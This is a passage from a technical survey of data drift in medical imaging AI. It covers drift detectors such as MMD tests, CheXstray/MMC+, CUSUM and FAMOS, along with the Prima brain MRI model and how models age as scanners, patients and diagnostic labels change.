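The kernel k measures how similar two embeddings are. It is usually k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. The parameter σ sets how quickly it falls. If the image distribution has not changed, images from different windows are about as similar as images from the same window, and the terms roughly cancel.

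Suppose each embedding is a single number and 2σ² is 1. The reference window holds four images, all with the value 0, and the current window holds four with the values −1, −1, 1 and 1. Both windows average 0, so comparing their averages would not reveal the difference. The average similarity is 1 within the reference window, 0.51 within the current window and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77.

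A permutation test shows whether 0.77 is large. It pools the eight images, splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, and recalculates MMD² each time. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.77. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, so chance would rarely produce such a gap. With hundreds of images there are too many splits to try them all, so researchers typically draw about a thousand at random.

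### One classifier through the first wave

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. They kept only images from the ten most-used machines, which accounted for about 98% of the total, so new equipment is unlikely to explain their results. They fine-tuned a classifier for 14 findings on 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016, then left it unchanged. A text-processing program extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports. Few studies of imaging AI follow one model at one hospital system over time, as this one does.

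They compared three detectors, all of which used MMD with a permutation test.

| Detector | What it compares |
|---|---|
| TAE | 512 numbers per image from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them |
| BBSD (black box shift detection) | The classifier's 14 outputs |
| TAE + BBSD | Both together |

The pandemic analysis used the combined detector. Each window held 500 images from about 30 days, with a 30-day gap between the reference and current windows. The detector signalled drift around the first wave of COVID-19 and again around its end, both times with some delay, although the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level. Both windows moved forward together, so the detector compared each month with a recent one. COVID-19 images therefore soon became part of the reference, which probably explains why the detector reacted to both the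 beginning and the end of the wave.

A steady AUROC is limited evidence that the classifier remained reliable. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the classifier was not penalised for failing to recognise the new disease. An average over 14 findings can also hide a fall in one of them. Kore and colleagues tested this by over-representing patients from one hospital site in the current window. The averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately was more sensitive, but it was noisy and gave staff a lot to monitor. The labels could also have drifted, as PadChest's may have, because they came from radiologists' reports.

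To simulate smaller changes, the team drew 4,000 images for each window and replaced between 5% and 50% of the current window with images from one group, such as men or intensive-care patients. Larger changes were easier to detect. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and a detector using only the classifier's outputs did nearly as well.

Sensitivity varied a lot between groups. Replacing 5% of the window with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined detector, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Young adults were only 6% of the patients, so the smaller replacement nearly doubled their share, while the larger one raised the share of over-65s from 62% to about 73%. Rarity does not fully explain these differences, because the detectors were more sensitive to extra inpatients, the largest patient class, than to extra outpatients. Kore and colleagues could not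 say why, and they warn that a detector may protect some groups of patients better than others.

The number of images per window mattered most for practical use. With 500 images, the combined detector never came close to detecting an increase in male patients, even when additional X-rays of men replaced half the window. With 4,000, it detected the increase once they replaced 40%, which would raise the share of men to 70% if half the patients are usually men. Trillium's archive averages about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so even this large hospital system would need a month of images to detect a very obvious change. A small hospital might need a year. The pandemic was detectable with only 500 images per window, presumably because it altered the X-rays far more than a change in the sex ratio does.

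### CheXstray and MMC+

The Ontario detectors used only the images and the classifier's outputs. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, had already built a system that also monitors the file headers, with fields such as the patient's age, the machine's manufacturer and the direction of the beam. Every day, CheXstray compares the last 30 days with a reference set, one component at a time. The gaps come on different scales, so it standardises them before adding them up:

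MMC = Σ αᵢ × (ψᵢ − ζᵢ) ÷ ηᵢ

MMC stands for multi-modal concordance. The gap for component i is ψᵢ, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its average and standard deviation in normal conditions. If the gap in patients' ages is usually 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.30 is standardized to 2. The weight αᵢ is larger for components that rose and fell with the model's AUROC on earlier data. CheXstray then reverses the sign, so a lower score means more drift.

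The team tested it on PadChest, a Spanish collection whose images retain their dates. They trained a classifier on X-rays taken before 2013 and ran it on the 2014 images in date order. AUROC showed no visible drop over the year, so they introduced drift themselves. When they included side views, which the classifier had never trained on, AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the concordance score fell to about −4. With side views alone, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8.

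The concordance score tracked performance less closely when Soin and colleagues added three children's X-rays for every adult one. The score fell sharply, but AUROC for pneumonia fell only modestly. They still consider the alarm justified, because regulators rarely clear such tools for use on children. They also acknowledge that PadChest is a curated research collection and that a live hospital would be a better test.

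Merkow and colleagues ran that harder test with MMC+, an updated version of CheXstray. MMC+ gets its embeddings from MedImageInsight, a foundation model for medical images, whereas CheXstray needed a network trained on local X-rays. It also replaces the statistical tests inside the score. One of those, the chi-squared test, is undefined when a category appears that was missing from the reference set, as happens when a hospital buys a new model of scanner. For continuous data, MMC+ uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. It also estimates how much the score would vary by chance given the number of images, so a month with few images has a wide margin of error.

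The classifier in the MMC+ study was trained to detect nine findings on X-rays taken at Massachusetts General Hospital from July to September 2019, and the next three months served as the reference. The study then tracked the fixed classifier on 78,181 images from January 2020 to June 2021, using a language model to extract the correct answers from the radiologists' reports. The drift score, where higher here means more drift, was steady for about two months. It rose sharply in mid-March 2020, just after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, and never returned to its old level. Unlike the Ontario detector, MMC+ kept its reference window fixed in 2019.

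Here the classifier's performance did change, both improving and declining. The table shows how often AUROC, calculated over 30-day windows, stayed within three standard deviations of its 2019 level.

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
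| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 100% | 88.5% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% |

Performance did not always get worse when it left the usual range. AUROC for lung opacity improved from May 2020, while AUROC for cardiomegaly fell and stayed low. A possible reason for the fall is that, according to the header data, AP views rose from less than 20% of the images at first to more than 40% by mid-2020, and an AP view makes a normal heart look enlarged.

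Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests because it comes from a single event at a single hospital. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, and the score stayed high from March 2020 onwards, so the two columns largely compare a few months before the pandemic with the period after it began.

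The team also showed that a hospital could reset the monitor by replacing the 2019 reference with images from the last three months of 2020. The score then returned to its normal range. But resetting the monitor does not change the classifier, and AUROC for cardiomegaly was still low. A hospital that reset the reference without first checking the model would stop the alarm without fixing the classifier.

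Monitoring each department separately can make the cause of drift easier to find. The emergency room's score followed the hospital's overall pattern, while one outpatient operating room produced no X-rays for 50 days and then went back to normal. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a product used at several hospitals and found that monitoring each hospital separately detected drift better than pooling their results. The F1 score, which combines missed drifts and false alarms, improved by 1.4% to 10.3%.

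### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A permutation test evaluates each window separately, while control charts, long used in factory quality control, track a measurement over time. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) applied two such charts to radiology images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical AI.

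The simpler one, a three-sigma chart, raises an alarm when a day's value is more than three standard deviations from the normal average. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations from day to day:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k)

Here x_t is the value on day t. The allowance k, usually half a standard deviation, is subtracted every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and the sum can't fall below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h, usually four standard deviations. A second sum tracks downward changes in the same way.

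Suppose a hospital measures how far its images are, on average, from a typical training image. The normal value is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so k is 0.01 and h is 0.08. On day 4, a protocol change raises the average to about 0.23.

| Day | Value | Value − mean − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.22 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.23 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
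| 5 | 0.24 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.22 | +0.01 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.23 | +0.02 | 0.09 (alarm) |

The CUSUM alarm comes on the fourth day of the new protocol. The three-sigma chart would not have raised an alarm all week, since no value went above 0.26. But CUSUM can also miss small changes. If the protocol had raised the average by only 0.01, the allowance would have cancelled the rise each day, and only a chance run of high values would have set off the alarm. A smaller k or h catches such changes sooner but produces more false alarms. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes this trade-off as the central choice in designing a control chart and recommends that hospitals get a statistician's help with it.

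Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In one test, the images were CT slices seen from above or below, with up to 1% from other angles. From day 31, that share rose to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, and the three-sigma chart raised one on day 34. In another test, they mixed other kinds of scan, such as CT and bone X-rays, into a stream of chest X-rays, and CUSUM detected them on the first day.

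Children's chest X-rays were harder to detect. CUSUM detected them quickly when they made up 3% to 5% of the images, but it also gave false alarms before any had appeared, perhaps because older teenagers' X-rays look much like adults'.

The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of chart. For the CT slices, an autoencoder's embeddings identified 1.4% of the wrong-angle images, compared with 98.5% for a network trained to tell the angles apart. Simple statistics such as average brightness could not distinguish chest X-rays from other scans, although pixel statistics did reveal changes in CT reconstruction. The tests simulated crude errors, and a new reconstruction kernel would be a much subtler change. The CT slices were also only 28 by 28 pixels.

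### FAMOS in two NHS trusts

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few reports describe monitoring in daily practice. They write from the Mayo Clinic, which has released 17 algorithms into its own radiology departments. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* by installing a monitoring system at two NHS trusts. They ran it with two commercial AI tools on old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. The system is federated, so the images stay at each hospital and only summary results leave it.

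FAMOS monitors three things, beginning with the images. It turns each X-ray into an embedding with RAD-DINO, a foundation model from Microsoft, and calculates how far the embedding is from the average, adjusted for the normal spread. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real problems, most often a badly positioned patient. The number flagged means little, because they set the cut-off so that slightly under 10% of images would exceed it whatever their quality.

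FAMOS monitors the AI tools' outputs with a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. For every finding, it estimates how likely the tool is to report it in a patient of that age and sex, then tests whether the odds have doubled or halved. If the expected chance is 20%, a positive result adds ln(2 ÷ 1.2), or 0.51, to the running sum for doubled odds, and a negative one subtracts ln(1.2), or 0.18. If the expected chance is 50%, a positive result adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. An increase in older patients should therefore not set off an alarm merely because older people have more findings.

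Most outputs were stable. One tool began to report a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings in the aorta less often. The other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. Some of these signals may be due to chance. The team accepted a false-alarm rate of about 5% for each chart, so a tool with 20 findings, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, would produce about two false signals. The team did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether the tools made mistakes when the signals appeared.

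In the third part, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at around 72% at the first site but rose from about 70% to about 83% at the second, according to the team's statistical model. The readers at the second site may have been relying on the AI too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. It's unclear which, because there were no correct answers to check against. Either way, a service that measures its AI by how often doctors agree with it could mistake a change in the doctors for an improvement in the model.

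The study's most useful result may be its loss of the second site's monitoring data. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract it too late, so they have no image or output results for that hospital. Drift often takes months to notice, so monitoring systems need to keep their records for longer than 30 days.

### Identifying the type of shift

An alarm doesn't tell a hospital what to do. Bayes' rule suits a change in prevalence and score alignment suits a new machine, but alignment makes a tool miss cases if the disease has really become more common. In 2025, the first author of the alignment method published a way to distinguish the two. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, proceed as follows:

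1. Test for drift in the model's outputs and, separately, in embeddings from a self-supervised network.
2. If either test raises an alarm, estimate the current prevalence of the disease from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images, whose diagnoses are known, so that they have the same prevalence.
4. Compare the embeddings again. If the gap has disappeared, the cause is prevalence shift alone.
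5. If the gap remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and now match, prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise, only the images have changed.

Suppose pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% of chest X-rays. The method draws a new reference set from older images, in which 20% of patients have pneumonia. If this set looks like the current images, the change in prevalence could explain the drift by itself.

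The researchers tested this on PadChest, American mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by changing the mix of patients or machines. With 1,000 PadChest images, tests on the embeddings detected a change in scanners or in the proportion of women every time, but a rise in pneumonia only 65% of the time. Tests on the outputs were better at detecting changes in prevalence and worse at detecting the others. Together, the two kinds of test detected nearly every shift. Surprisingly, a network trained on everyday photographs produced some of the best embeddings.

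With about 500 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shift 91% of the time and changes in the images 87% of the time. When prevalence and the proportion of women changed together, it was right 75% of the time. It cannot tell a new scanner from new patients, because both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding header data to distinguish the two.

COVID-19 would have been a difficult case for this method, which assumes that people with the disease look the same on the images as before. Resampling old cases of pneumonia would not produce the pattern that COVID-19 causes, so the embeddings would still differ. The method has no category for a new disease, so it would probably have reported changed images, with or without changed prevalence.

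### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

The main objection to all these detectors is that they don't measure whether a model is making more mistakes, which is what a hospital wants to know. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the embeddings shift but the model's scores stay exactly the same. The last step of most classifiers multiplies the numbers in the embedding by fixed weights and adds the results. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the score is the first minus the second. An image at (3, 1) scores 2. If a new scanner adds 2 to both numbers, the image moves to (5, 3) and still scores 2.

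Badea and colleagues tested two public chest X-ray classifiers. Their embeddings had 1,024 numbers but they had only 18 outputs, so an embedding could move in many directions without changing the outputs. In six tests, the researchers shifted 2,000 images along such directions. A drift detector using the embeddings raised an alarm in all six tests, while one using the outputs for five common findings raised none. The classifiers' accuracy did not measurably change.

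They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding noise, blurring or rotating them. The embedding detector raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output detector in 52%. In a typical test, only about 13% of the movement in the embeddings was in directions that could affect the outputs.

The best predictor of harm depended on the kind of harm. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Its error was less than half that of a simple baseline, while the embeddings did no better than the baseline. The embeddings best predicted losses in AUROC, for which the average probability did worse than the baseline. This fits the mammography examples, in which a uniform shift in scores left the AUROC unchanged. The classifiers had AUROCs of only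 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75, so the signals might rank differently for a better model.

Harmful drift that goes undetected is more worrying than a false alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated non-imaging classifier whose precision (the share of its flags that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate access to the correct answers detected the decline soon after it began, and one that received them a week late took longer. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for some diagnoses, the monitor never detected the decline within the simulated period.

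A detector that receives only the images and the model's outputs cannot detect pure concept drift. If doctors change what counts as a positive result, as the National Lung Screening Trial did in its third round, but the images stay the same, the model's outputs also stay the same. Similarly, fewer newly admitted COVID-19 patients could die while their X-rays look as they did before, and a detector monitoring the model that predicts those deaths would miss the change.

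Defenders of the detectors accept most of this and argue for a more modest use. Kore and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to test the model against expert labels, which are too expensive to collect all the time. They also point out that drift can make such a test misleading. Suppose a hospital tests the model every month on 90 men and 10 women, matching the proportions of its patients, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the patient proportions reverse but the test sample doesn't, the measured rate is still 9.2%, while the true rate has risen to 18.8%. A detector would show that the sample no longer matches the patients.

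Merkow and colleagues reply that a low score at least allows a hospital to check less often. But in their own table, AUROC for cardiomegaly was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows with a low score.

Badea and colleagues propose keeping several monitors and responding differently to each. If only the embeddings trigger an alarm, staff should look for a new device, protocol or data route. If the outputs have changed as well, the model may be at fault, and human review or recalibration could be justified once there is supporting evidence. Diagnoses that arrive later, or the registries that compare AI results with radiologists' reports, show whether accuracy fell. This approach keeps false alarms manageable. In their tests on unaltered images, the detectors gave one or two false alarms in every 30 windows, so a hospital that tested a fresh window each day could expect one or two a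 month. That rate is tolerable if staff spend an hour checking the equipment log after each alarm, but not if they take the model out of service each time.

The pandemic was in one respect an easy test of drift detectors, because hospitals already knew about COVID-19. Detectors are more useful when nobody has announced the change. In Grampian, the mammography tool's recall rate jumped when the machines' software changed. A CUSUM on the tool's outputs would probably have raised an alarm within days, but it could not have shown whether the additional women recalled had cancer.

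## Prima, a brain MRI model trained on two decades of scans and reports

The chest X-ray classifiers that researchers followed through the pandemic were trained on six months of images or less. One way to prepare for drift is to train on a hospital's entire archive instead, so that the training data cover many scanners, protocols and patients. A team at the University of Michigan did this with Prima, a vision-language model for brain MRI. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built Prima and tested it on the following year's scans.

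### The UM220K archive

On 31 May 2023, the team searched the archive of Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, for every MRI of the head, brain, eye sockets, face or neck since radiology there went digital more than 20 years earlier. The search returned 279,908 studies, each containing all the scans from one examination. The team removed 56,502 that had no radiologist's report, 1,744 with fewer than two scans and 515 with corrupted data. The remaining 221,147 studies, from more than 170,000 patients, make up UM220K. They contain 5.6 million scans, or sequences, about 25 per study.

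The scans come from many hospitals and imaging centres in Michigan and other states and were not selected for image quality. Later years contribute more scans because the number of MRIs in the archive doubled about every six years. If growth was steady from 2005 to 2023, about 57% of the studies date from the last six years and only 14% from the first six. Training mostly on fairly recent scans should help Prima with the next year's patients.

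Before training, the team resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and converted the slices to a thickness of at least 4 millimetres. This probably reduces one kind of acquisition shift, because it makes slices from modern 3D scans about as thick as those from older 2D scans. It cannot remove changes in contrast, such as the 30% rise in contrast between grey and white matter after the scanner upgrades in Montreal, and it discards detail that might reveal a small lesion.

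### Matching scans to summarised reports

Prima's training has five steps:

1. A compression network cuts every sequence into small blocks and turns each block into a short code.
2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, combines the codes from one sequence. It also takes the sequence's name as input, for example "AX_T2", because the same brightness means different things in different types of MRI scan.
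3. Another transformer merges the sequences into one embedding for the whole study.
4. A language model turns a summary of the radiologist's report into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts the image and text networks so that each study ends up close to its own report and far from other patients' reports.
5. The team freezes the image networks and trains a small classifier on their embeddings to recognise 52 diagnoses, including strokes, infections and brain tumours.

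Labelling so many studies by hand was impractical, so OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted the 52 diagnoses from the reports. An expert in neuroradiology checked a sample covering five of the diagnoses and found that GPT-4 was right 94% of the time.

Step 4 uses a method called contrastive learning. For study i in a batch, the quantity that training tries to minimise is:

loss = −ln [ exp(T × sᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(T × sᵢⱼ) ]

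Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between study i and report j, which is at most 1, and T is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. A corresponding term compares each report with all the studies in the same way.

Suppose a batch has three studies and T is 5. If a study's similarity is 0.8 to its own report and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two, the fraction in brackets is 0.93 and the loss is 0.08. If its similarity to the second report is also 0.8, the fraction drops to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.71. Training then pushes the study away from that second report, even if both patients have the same disease. The same happens with healthy patients, whose reports were almost interchangeable. About 40% of the training studies had no significant abnormality, so the team sampled abnormal studies four times as often to put fewer normal ones in each batch.

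The summaries in step 4 matter for drift. GPT-3.5 reduced every report to a list of its main findings, leaving out normal structures, comparisons with earlier scans and incidental wording. When the team trained a version on the full reports, it overfitted to features of the text unrelated to diagnosis, and its AUROC on the later test was 0.875, compared with 0.901 for the version trained on summaries. In an archive spanning two decades, one such feature could be the date. Older scans look different from newer ones and older reports follow different templates, so a model could match many scans to their reports by period without learning anything about diagnosis.

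### The test on the following year's scans

The team then ran Prima on all the brain MRIs the health system performed between 1 June 2023 and 30 May 2024. The results did not affect patients' care. The journal version, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026), reports 29,431 studies, four fewer than the preprint. The mean AUROC over the 52 diagnoses was 0.920 when the classifier also had the patient's clinical history and the reason for the scan, and 0.901 with images alone. The scores ranged from 0.783 for arachnoid cysts, which are usually harmless pockets of fluid, to 0.997 for high-grade gliomas, which are fast-growing brain tumours.

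Much of this performance comes from the local labels. The team froze several encoders pretrained by others on everyday photographs or general medical images, then trained the same kind of classifier on top of them with UM220K. The best reached 0.880, only 0.02 below Prima. When the models had to match scans directly to disease names without a classifier, Prima scored 0.757 and the others performed at about chance. The classifier is most vulnerable to changes in labelling, but it is much faster to retrain than the image networks, which took about 50 days to train.

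Prima's AUROC was 0.90 on Siemens scanners and 0.92 on both Philips and GE scanners. It was 0.90 or 0.91 for patients from every region of Michigan and from other states, and 0.91 or 0.92 for each of four radiologists whose reports supplied the correct answers. These comparisons are between different patients, so they cannot show how Prima's performance would change if a hospital replaced a Siemens scanner with a GE one. Lyu and colleagues do not report results by field strength or by year, and the earlier studies of brain MRI suggest that changes within one manufacturer's range of scanners can also alter the images.

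The team's examples of errors are more informative about new equipment. Prima recognised a tumour on the hearing nerve in an ordinary contrast-enhanced scan but missed it in a specialised inner-ear sequence. The team attributes the error to poor contrast around the tumour and to the rarity of that sequence in UM220K. Prima also struggled with scans that covered only part of the brain. Every new sequence is rare in an archive at first, so a hospital that introduces one should expect similar errors until it has collected enough examples.

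The next-year test, unlike a random split of the archive, included any changes that had occurred by May 2024. It also did not exclude any difficult patients. But the average test scan was only about six months newer than the end of the training data. If a scanner lasts ten years, a hospital replaces about a tenth of its scanners each year, so most of the test scans probably came from machines already represented in UM220K.

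The team also calculated how many studies they needed to show that Prima was better than an earlier model at separating normal from abnormal scans, and did not design the test to measure ageing. Detecting a loss in performance would require comparing the score for the test year with a score on held-out scans from the training years. An average over 52 diagnoses can also stay level while performance on a few of them gets worse, as could have happened with the 14 findings in Ontario.

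### Patients who appear in both sets

Some patients were almost certainly in both the training archive and the test set. UM220K averages about 1.3 studies per patient, and people with brain tumours or multiple sclerosis are scanned regularly. Lyu and colleagues included everyone scanned during the test year and do not mention removing people with earlier scans. One of their examples follows a patient whose tumour became malignant seven years after treatment.

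This overlap in patients could make the result look better than it would be for new patients. Several of the 52 labels describe lasting features, such as a cavity left by surgery or a tube that drains fluid from the brain. If Prima trained on a patient's 2022 scan with the label "resection cavity", it might recognise the same unusual anatomy in 2023. The overlap is realistic for predicting how Prima would perform at Michigan Medicine the next year, because the hospital will also see returning patients. It is a problem for measuring how the model's performance changes as it ages, because the proportion of patients who were in the training data falls over the years. Some of the drop in performance would then come from the larger share of new patients rather than from changes in the images.

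The same laboratory handled patient overlap differently in a later model, Neuro-VL. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, split their archive at 1 July 2025 and moved every study of any patient seen in both periods to the held-out set. This keeps patients from appearing in both sets, but it also puts scans from before the cut-off into the test, which makes it a less clean test on new scans. To test cleanly on both new patients and new scans, a team could discard the held-out patients' older scans.

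### Measuring ageing with a drift matrix

To measure how a model ages, researchers need several versions of it with different training cut-offs. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, did this with data from outside medicine. They divided each dated collection into periods, trained a model on everything up to the end of period i, and tested it on period j:

Mᵢⱼ = performance on period j of the model trained on data up to period i

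They held back 30% of each period's data, so the diagonal of this drift matrix (i = j) gives each model's score on unseen examples from its last training period. Cells where j is later than i give its score on data from after its training period. The table gives invented AUROCs for a brain MRI model.

| Trained on scans up to | Tested on 2014 | Tested on 2017 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
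| 2014 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2020 | | | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2023 | | | | 0.92 |

Holzinger and Colletti's decay score is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the future cells. Here it is 0.905 − 0.858, or about 0.05.

Comparing scores along a row can be misleading, because some years may be harder than others. The model trained on data up to 2017 scores 0.91 on scans from 2017 and 0.87 on scans from 2020. But the model trained up to 2020 scores only 0.89 on the 2020 scans. Half of the four-point drop therefore comes from the harder test year, and retraining would recover only the other half.

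Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, avoid this problem by comparing models of different ages on the same test year. Their ageing formula for a model that is Δ years old is:

A(Δ) = average over years t of (AUROCₜ − AUROCₜ₋Δ) ÷ (AUROCₜ − 0.5)

AUROCₜ is the score of a model trained in year t, and AUROCₜ₋Δ is the score of one trained Δ years earlier, both tested on year t. The denominator subtracts 0.5 so that the loss is a share of the newer model's performance above chance. In the table, a model three years out of date loses 7% on average, and one nine years out of date loses (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.42, or 24%.

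Holzinger and Colletti tested how well image models could tell male from female pupils in 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The best convolutional networks, a common type of image model, scored about 93% on portraits from the period they were trained on and lost nearly 14 percentage points on later ones. Frozen pretrained encoders started lower and lost 8 to 10 points. The encoders may have had an advantage, because their pretraining on modern image collections had probably exposed them to later hairstyles and clothes. Most models lost only about 3 points of AUROC on a text task, sorting scientific papers by subject, so how quickly models age depends heavily on the task.

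Xiong and colleagues applied their formula to models that predict suicide attempts from health records at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. A model trained on all the data up to a given year, as Prima was, lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. A model trained on one year's data lost more than 17% after eight years. A model trained with a method designed for the worst case lost only about 5%, but it had the lowest AUROC when new, so a small loss is not enough to recommend a model.

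If Prima's AUROC of 0.92 fell as fast as that of the model trained on all the records, it would drop by about 0.01 in one year and 0.05 in eight. Records and images probably change at different rates, so these figures only indicate the possible scale. A drop of 0.01 is smaller than the difference in AUROC between Siemens and GE scanners in the Prima study and would be hard to notice in a one-year test, but a drop of 0.05 would matter to patients.

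The chest X-ray studies in Ontario and Massachusetts each followed one fixed classifier over time, which gives roughly one row of a drift matrix. Neither study compared its classifier with newer versions, so a drop in performance could come from harder scans that year, the model's age, or both.

UM220K would suit a full matrix because its dated scans span about two decades. Lyu and colleagues trained Prima on 10%, 20% and 50% of the archive and showed that more data improved its performance. Training it instead on the scans up to each of several cut-off dates would fill in the rows. The full model took about 50 days to train on one machine with eight graphics processors, so ten cut-offs would take up to 500 machine-days. The team had six such machines, and the earlier cut-offs would take less time because they include fewer scans.

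A test that retrained only Prima's classifier on scans up to, say, 2014 and kept its existing image networks would overstate how well a model from that year could have handled later scans. Those networks have already learned from scans up to 2023, including sequences that did not exist in 2014.

### Changes in the text

A vision-language model can also drift because of its text. Prima uses text in several places, and each can change while the scanner stays the same:

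| Text | Role in Prima | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | Train the image networks and supply the 52 labels | New templates, terms or disease definitions |
| Sequence names | Input for every sequence | A new scanner or protocol uses different names |
| Clinical history and reason for the scan | Extra input for the classifier | Doctors order scans for new reasons or use a new form |

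Sequence names look like the smallest risk. The team sometimes replaced the name with "unk" (unknown) during training, and a version without names had an AUROC of 0.899, almost the same as the full model. A missing name would therefore have little effect on performance, although a wrong name might have more.

The clinical history is a bigger concern because it raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.920. One OpenAI model extracts the history from the report, and another turns it into 1,536 numbers, which the classifier uses alongside 10,240 from the images. If OpenAI withdrew the second model, the hospital would have to retrain the classifier on the numbers from a replacement, even if its scans, patients and doctors had not changed. In this study, the history comes from the finished radiology report, but in daily use Prima would have to work from the doctor's request, which might be shorter or worded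 differently.

Changes in disease definitions are harder to handle because summarising a report does not update its diagnosis. The records that Xiong and colleagues used include a comparable change, when American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 international diagnostic codes to ICD-10 in 2015. On patients from 2020, the model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for the one trained on records up to 2015. Other things also changed over those four years, so the new codes may not explain all of the difference.

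### One tumour under three classifications

Pathologists classify brain tumours using a World Health Organization (WHO) system that, until 2016, relied mainly on how tumour cells look under a microscope. The 2016 revision added genetic markers, especially mutations in the IDH genes, and the 2021 revision gave genetics more weight. As a result, some tumours would have received different diagnoses depending on the year.

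| Tumour | 2007 edition | 2016 revision | 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint mass in a 60-year-old, cells look slow-growing, no IDH mutation, mutation in the TERT promoter | Diffuse astrocytoma, grade II | Diffuse astrocytoma, IDH-wildtype, grade II | Glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype, grade 4 |
| Bright mass with a dead centre in a 35-year-old, IDH mutation | Glioblastoma, grade IV | Glioblastoma, IDH-mutant, grade IV | Astrocytoma, IDH-mutant, grade 4 |

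Prima has separate labels for low-grade and high-grade glioma. The 60-year-old's scan would count as low grade under the first two editions and high grade under the third, which is concept drift because the image itself is unchanged. The 35-year-old's tumour stays high grade but is no longer called "glioblastoma". GPT-4 labelled only reports that had passed a keyword filter, which would have missed this patient if its keywords for high-grade glioma did not include the new name.

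Lyu and colleagues do not discuss the revisions, so the effect on Prima is an inference. Their paper does contain both older and newer names. One example patient has a "diffuse astrocytoma, WHO II", an older name, and another has a "diffuse midline glioma, H3 K27-altered", which the 2021 revision introduced. If the archive grew steadily, about 24% of UM220K would date from the last two years before the search, roughly the period since that revision. If 100 scans like the 60-year-old's were spread through the archive in the same proportion, about 76 would be labeled "low grade" and 24 "high grade". A classifier trained on them would give such a scan about a 24% chance of being high grade, although all 100 are high grade under the current rules.

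Contrastive training could add to the confusion. A batch might contain a 2012 scan and a 2022 scan of the same kind of tumour, with reports that use different names for it. The loss would push each scan away from the other's report, so the image networks might learn to separate the two tumours even though they differ only in when they were named.

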